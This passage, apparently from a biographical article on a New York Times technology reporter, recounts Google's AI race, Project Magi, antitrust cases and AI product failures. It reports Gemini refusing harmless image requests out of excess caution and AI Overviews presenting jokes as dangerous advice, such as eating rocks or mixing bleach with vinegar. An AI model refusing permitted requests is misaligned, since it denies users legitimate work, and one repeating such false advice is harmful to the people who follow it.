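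The two investigations give different accounts of El Mahdi El Mhamdi, a researcher who left Google in early 2023. The Times reported that Google had refused in January 2022 to let him publish a paper on the security and privacy risks of large AI models. Google's reviewers had asked for substantial changes, so he released it through his university. He told Bloomberg about a paper from late 2022, and said he had volunteered to drop his Google affiliation after the company questioned his participation. The accounts may describe two stages of one dispute or two different papers. He blamed Google in both, but a refusal to let him publish is a more serious charge than a disagreement over affiliation.

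### Project Magi

Between those two investigations, on 16 April, the Times published Grant's *Google Devising Radical Search Changes to Beat Back A.I. Rivals*. Fortune (2023) repeated its report that Google had reacted with "panic", a word Grant took from internal messages, when it learned that Samsung might replace Google with Bing as the default search engine on its phones. The Samsung contract was worth an estimated $3 billion a year to Google, and a similar contract with Apple, worth about $20 billion, was up for renewal that year.

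Google's employees assumed that Samsung was interested in Bing because of its new AI features, but Grant wrote that this was unclear and that Samsung might still stay with Google. Samsung and Microsoft declined to comment.

Google was developing an entirely new search engine, which was at an early stage and had no timetable. Separately, it was developing AI features for its existing search engine under the name Magi. More than 160 people worked on Magi full time, according to one person with knowledge of the project. Users would be able to ask follow-up questions, and ads would stay in the results. Internal documents described a plan to release the features to at most one million people in the United States, rising to 30 million by the end of the year, according to the text in NZ Herald.

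A Google spokeswoman, Lara Levin, said that not every "brainstorm deck or product idea leads to a launch", but this one largely did. The planning document pointed to a public release in May, and at its conference that month Google presented an experimental search feature that wrote a summary answer and took follow-up questions, as Kahn described.

### An AI life coach and a history of the race

In April 2023 Google merged its two main AI research groups, DeepMind and Brain. In August, Grant reported on what the combined group was testing, in an article reprinted as *Would you take life advice from AI?* (The New York Times, 2023). According to documents, Google DeepMind was working on tools for at least 21 types of personal and professional task, including life advice, tutoring and financial budgets. A contractor, Scale AI, had assembled more than 100 experts with doctorates to test the tools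 and a larger group of workers to assess the answers. One sample question came from someone who couldn't afford to attend a close friend's wedding and wanted to know how to tell her.

Grant contrasted this with a presentation from the previous December, in which Google's safety experts had warned executives that people who took life advice from AI could suffer "diminished health and well-being" and a "loss of agency". They said some users might become so dependent on a chatbot that they thought it was sentient. A Google employee had already concluded that LaMDA was sentient.

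A DeepMind spokesperson replied that the company ran many such evaluations and that isolated samples did not represent its product plans. That objection is reasonable, and Grant had noted that Google might never use the tools. The documents are better evidence of a change in Google's attitude than of its product plans. In March Google had barred Bard from giving medical, financial or legal advice, and five months later it was testing an assistant that could draw up a budget.

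The Times ended the year with a series on the AI race that Grant wrote with Metz, Weise and Mike Isaac, who covered Facebook. Metz and colleagues began the first article with Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015. The second appeared on 5 December 2023, with Weise first in the byline and Grant third. The reporters interviewed more than 80 executives and researchers for it, according to the blog New Savanna (2023).

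The second article, The New York Times' *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023), also covers Google's reaction to ChatGPT and gives more detail about Walker's meeting. One Friday in December 2022, Walker told four employees that the safety presentation they had spent weeks preparing was out of date and that they had to make new slides over the weekend. Pichai had decided to get a range of AI products ready immediately, and Walker had to persuade the review council to agree. The reporters wrote that the company's whole agenda had changed in nine days. If they were counting from ChatGPT's release, the Friday was 9 December, which is consistent with Grant's report in January that the council had met less than two weeks after the launch.

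## Antitrust trials, faulty AI products and departure, 2023 to 2025

Grant covered two antitrust disputes, one about Google's search engine and the other about its app store. Google was defending itself in both when the Times published its history of the AI race in December 2023.

### What Google paid Apple

Phones and web browsers come with a default search engine, which handles whatever people type into the address bar. People can change it in the settings, but many never do. Google therefore pays companies such as Apple, Samsung and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, a share of the resulting advertising revenue to make its search engine the default. The US Justice Department and a group of states sued over these agreements in 2020, arguing that the payments shut rivals out of the best way to reach users. A search engine also improves with data on what people search for and click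 on, so a rival with few users has trouble catching up.

The Times published *Inside Google's Plan to Stop Apple From Getting Serious About Search* on 26 October 2023, during the trial. Google News lists the article under Grant's byline. Google had paid Apple about $18 billion in 2021 to be its default search engine, and had planned to contain Apple's own ambitions in search. The payments gave Apple a good reason to stay out of search, since it would presumably lose them if it replaced Google with its own search engine.

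Testimony a day later made the $18 billion figure more plausible. Prabhakar Raghavan, the executive responsible for search and advertising, said Google had paid $26.3 billion for default positions in 2021, Fortune (2023) reported. If both numbers are right, about two-thirds of the money went to Apple. Raghavan called the payments Google's biggest cost, though they amounted to 18% of its $146.4 billion in search advertising revenue. Google's payment to Apple rose to $20 billion in 2022, according to *Tech stands at a crossroads as Google antitrust verdict looms* (Li, 2024). Grant had given a similar figure for the contract in his April 2023 article on Samsung.

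Google argued that people use its search engine because it is good. One could reply that a company sure of this would not need to spend $26.3 billion on default positions, and a Google spokesman acknowledged to the Times that the default settings matter. But the payments alone don't prove the government's case, because other search engines can bid for the same positions and Google may have had to outbid them.

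### The Epic Games verdict

Epic Games, which makes the video game Fortnite, had sued Google over its Play store, where most Android phone users get their apps. In December 2023, a nine-person jury found that Google had broken antitrust law to extract fees from Epic and other developers and to limit competition. Grant reported that the jurors sided with Epic on all 11 questions after a month-long trial and little more than three hours of deliberation, according to a summary by the Benton Institute, which follows communications policy. He also covered Google's settlement with US states over the store, in which it agreed to let apps charge customers directly.

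As closing arguments in the Justice Department's search case against Google ended on 3 May 2024, Grant reported that the company's employees had mostly ignored the case and that some expected only fines and small changes to the business, according to Techmeme's *Google employees have mostly ignored the DOJ's antitrust case* (2024).

### The search case since 2024

In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text ads that appear beside search results.

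Yelp, a website where people review restaurants and other local businesses, sued Google later that month. In *Yelp v. Google*, Yelp's chief executive, Stoppelman (2024), accused Google of using its monopoly in general search to dominate local search and the advertising around it. Yelp's top lawyer said Mehta's decision, which found that Google had a monopoly, gave Yelp "a strong foundation". Google replied that the Federal Trade Commission had thrown out similar claims years earlier and that Mehta had recently done so too when he considered its treatment of specialised rivals in the Justice Department's case, according to Axios' *Yelp hits Google with antitrust lawsuit* (2024). Whether Grant wrote any Times article on the suit is unconfirmed.

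The employees who expected small changes have been roughly right so far. In September 2025, Mehta declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser. His final judgment lasts six years, requires Google to share some search data with competitors, and sets up a technical committee, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. The judgment also covers some generative AI products. But Google can still pay to be the default search engine, as the Knight-Georgetown Institute noted in describing a brief by eight economists, lawyers and technologists who want a stricter remedy.

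Both sides have appealed. Google filed first, on 16 January 2026, and asked for a pause during the appeal, according to Bloomberg's *Google to Appeal US Court Ruling of Illegal Monopoly in Search* (2026). MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict* reported that Google maintains it "prevailed in the marketplace fair and square" and that Apple and Mozilla chose the product that best served their users and earned them the most.

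The government's appeal is mainly about the payments. The U.S. Department of Justice argues in its *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026), filed on 21 October, that Mehta rejected a ban without first deciding whether competition could recover without one. The states warn that Google will be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. This seems the strongest objection, because the remedy allows the practice Mehta found illegal to continue, though with limits on the contracts. Google and the department have asked the appeals court to hear arguments as soon as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

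### Gemini's historical images

In February 2024 Google renamed its Bard chatbot Gemini and let it generate pictures of people, but had to switch that ability off within three weeks.

The Times covered the failure on 22 February under the headline "Google Chatbot's A.I. Images Put People of Color in Nazi-Era Uniforms" (AllSides, 2024). Grant probably wrote the article, but the Bangkok Post reprint has no byline to confirm it. Gemini had refused a user's request for a German soldier in 1943, but when he misspelled "soldier", it produced several people of colour in German uniforms. It also drew Chinese and Black couples on request but refused to draw white ones, telling users that it could not generate people "based on specific ethnicities and skin tones", although it had done so for the other couples.

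The cause was an attempt to correct bias. Image generators pick up bias from their training pictures, as language models do from text, and may draw nearly every doctor as a white man. According to Kahn (2024), in *What Google’s ‘woke’ AI image controversy says about AI*, Google seemed to have tried to fix this by adding hidden instructions to users' requests, telling the system to show ethnically diverse people, and by giving the model extra training on images of diverse groups. This works for a request like "a doctor", but the system applied the same correction to a German soldier in 1943 because it could not process context well enough to leave it out.

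Raghavan, who had testified about the default payments four months earlier, gave Google's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). He largely confirmed the first part of this account, writing that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people and had failed to allow for cases that clearly should not show one. Kahn thought the refusals happened because Google had told Gemini to reject requests for images of only white people, but Raghavan wrote that the model had become much more cautious than Google intended and had wrongly treated harmless requests as sensitive.

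Raghavan knew how the system worked, while Kahn was inferring it from outside. Still, general caution does not easily explain why Gemini would draw a Black couple but not a white one. Google could settle the question by publishing the instructions, but Raghavan's post didn't include them.

On Wednesday 21 February, Google said that showing a diverse variety of people was "generally a good thing" but that Gemini was "missing the mark here". On Thursday it stopped Gemini from generating images of people, and on Friday Raghavan apologised. Alphabet's shares fell by more than 4%, according to Kahn, and some critics called for Pichai to leave.

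The Times compared the episode with one from 2015, when Google Photos labelled two Black people as gorillas. The two errors were opposites, but Google first responded to both by turning off the feature involved. In 2015 it stopped the app from identifying anything as a gorilla, and that restriction was still in place nine years later.

That April the Times published an investigation into how technology companies had cut corners to gather training data for AI. Metz discussed the findings on the paper's podcast, The Daily. Grant's part in the investigation is unconfirmed.

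### False answers in search

Google's next failure was in search, its main product. At its conference in May 2024, it introduced AI Overviews, short written answers above the ordinary search results. It planned to offer them to more than a billion people by the end of the year.

The New York Times' *Google’s A.I. Search Errors Cause a Furor Online* (2024) gives examples of absurd and dangerous answers from AI Overviews. The feature told people to mix glue into pizza sauce so that the cheese would not slide off, and to eat at least one rock a day for vitamins and minerals. It also recommended cleaning a washing machine with chlorine bleach and white vinegar, which can produce chlorine gas when combined, and explained only in smaller type that the two should be added separately. The available copy of the article credits Kevin Roose as a contributor but does not show the main byline, so Grant's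 part is again unconfirmed.

Google described the mechanism in *AI Overviews*, a blog post at the end of the month. An ordinary chatbot answers from what it learned in training, while AI Overviews first run a search and then have a language model summarise the pages it finds. This should reduce invented facts, but the summary can only be as good as the pages. Hardly anyone had ever asked how many rocks to eat, and hardly any serious website discussed it, which Google calls a "data void". The search found a satirical article from The Onion, which a geological software company had republished on its site, and the model summarised it as though it were advice. The suggestion to use glue came from an old joke on Reddit.

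So the model often reproduced its source accurately but presented a joke as fact. Not every error came from a joke. AI Overviews also called Barack Obama the first Muslim president, and Google admitted that the system had misread pages in a small number of cases.

Google defended AI Overviews by saying it had found content policy violations in fewer than one in seven million distinct queries that produced one. Those policies concern harmful or obscene material, so an answer can be completely wrong without breaking them. On accuracy, Google said AI Overviews were about equal to featured snippets, the extracts from websites that it already placed above some results, but it gave no figures for either.

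Google was right that some of the worst examples were fake. The Times had to correct its article after including one, a supposed recommendation to jump off the Golden Gate Bridge as a remedy for depression. A Google spokeswoman said the result had never appeared. Screenshots are weak evidence in a case like this because anyone can edit one, and the real answer may change before a reporter can check it.

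Grant's follow-up, The New York Times' *Google Rolls Back A.I. Search Feature After Flubs and Flaws* (2024), used a better method. The newspaper tried the six queries that Google had used to demonstrate AI Overviews to the public. Only one, about science projects for a 12-year-old, still consistently produced an AI answer. A question about coffee stains now led to an extract from a carpet cleaner's website. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Google reportedly scales back AI Overviews to fix mistakes* (2024) confirms that Grant wrote the article.

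Google had picked these six queries to show the feature at its best, so losing five of them suggests that the company had cut it back substantially. Six queries are a tiny sample, however, and Grant's article warned that results could vary by user and location. Anyone with a web browser could repeat the test, which is rarely possible with reporting based on unnamed sources.

Liz Reid, Google's head of search, had already acknowledged that the company had limited its use of jokes and forum posts as sources, tightened the rules for health questions, and made more than a dozen technical changes in all. Google told the Times that it was not pulling back from AI Overviews for the long term, which proved true.

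Patrick Hall, who teaches decision sciences at George Washington University, told the paper that Google "should have rolled this out more slowly". Google had tested AI features in search for a year before the launch, but the errors show that such testing reveals little about questions nobody has thought to ask. A financial analyst quoted in the earlier article thought Google had no choice but to move fast, even if it skipped a few steps. Google's executives had reasoned similarly before releasing Bard.

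### Departure from the Times

Grant left the Times in April 2025, before Mehta decided on a remedy in the search case. He wrote in a farewell post, "Working there was a dream come true." Roush quoted the post in a notice on 18 April but did not name a new employer.

Tripp Mickle, whom the Times had hired alongside Grant three years earlier, took over the Google beat within a week. He was to keep covering Apple, the other party to Google's default search agreement, until the paper found someone else (Roush, 2025, *Mickle to take on Google/Alphabet beat at NY Times*).

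### Google since April 2025

A month after Grant left, Google introduced AI Mode, a chatbot inside its search engine that takes follow-up questions. The Times article on the launch, reprinted in the Oman Observer as *Google unveils AI chatbot, signaling a new era for search* (2025), described Google as trying to disrupt its own search business before somebody else did. Search brought in nearly $200 billion in 2024, about a third more than in 2021, the last full year before ChatGPT.

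One warning sign came in May 2025, when Eddy Cue, a senior Apple executive, testified that Google search traffic had fallen for the first time in 22 years because people were using AI instead. Google said its total queries were still growing. Cue may have been describing only searches on Apple's devices, in which case both could be right. He was not a neutral witness, since Apple stood to lose billions of dollars a year if the court banned default payments, and evidence of new competition helped the case against a ban.

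By December 2025 OpenAI was worried in turn, and Altman had declared a "code red" of his own. In May 2026 Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, placed Gemini "at the top of the field" on *Is Google's new AI search killing the internet?*, an episode of the US radio programme On Point. He thought it was about as accurate as its competitors, which meant it was usually right and sometimes completely wrong.

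By then, Google was redesigning its search box around AI and said AI Mode had more than a billion monthly users. Google also added a box for follow-up questions to every AI Overview, and users cannot turn either feature off, according to Common Sense Media's *Google Search*. Ortiz (2026) noted in *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* that the Times questioned the reliability of AI Overviews again in April 2026.

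Websites have probably lost more from the change than Google has. Germain said that about 60% of searches now end without a click to another site. Roger Lynch, chief executive of the magazine publisher Condé Nast, has told his teams to plan for no visitors from search, though he expects a few. Pichai replied that publishers, like Google, were adapting to new habits, and that Google remained committed to connecting people with the web. A 2023 article that the Benton Institute lists under Grant's name covered an earlier stage of this, technology companies' retreat from news. Publishers already seemed resigned to losing much of that traffic for good.

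Google has also avoided a breakup so far. In September 2026 a federal judge in Virginia ordered it to open its advertising technology to competition but refused to split up the business, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*. The Justice Department praised the order but did not rule out an appeal.
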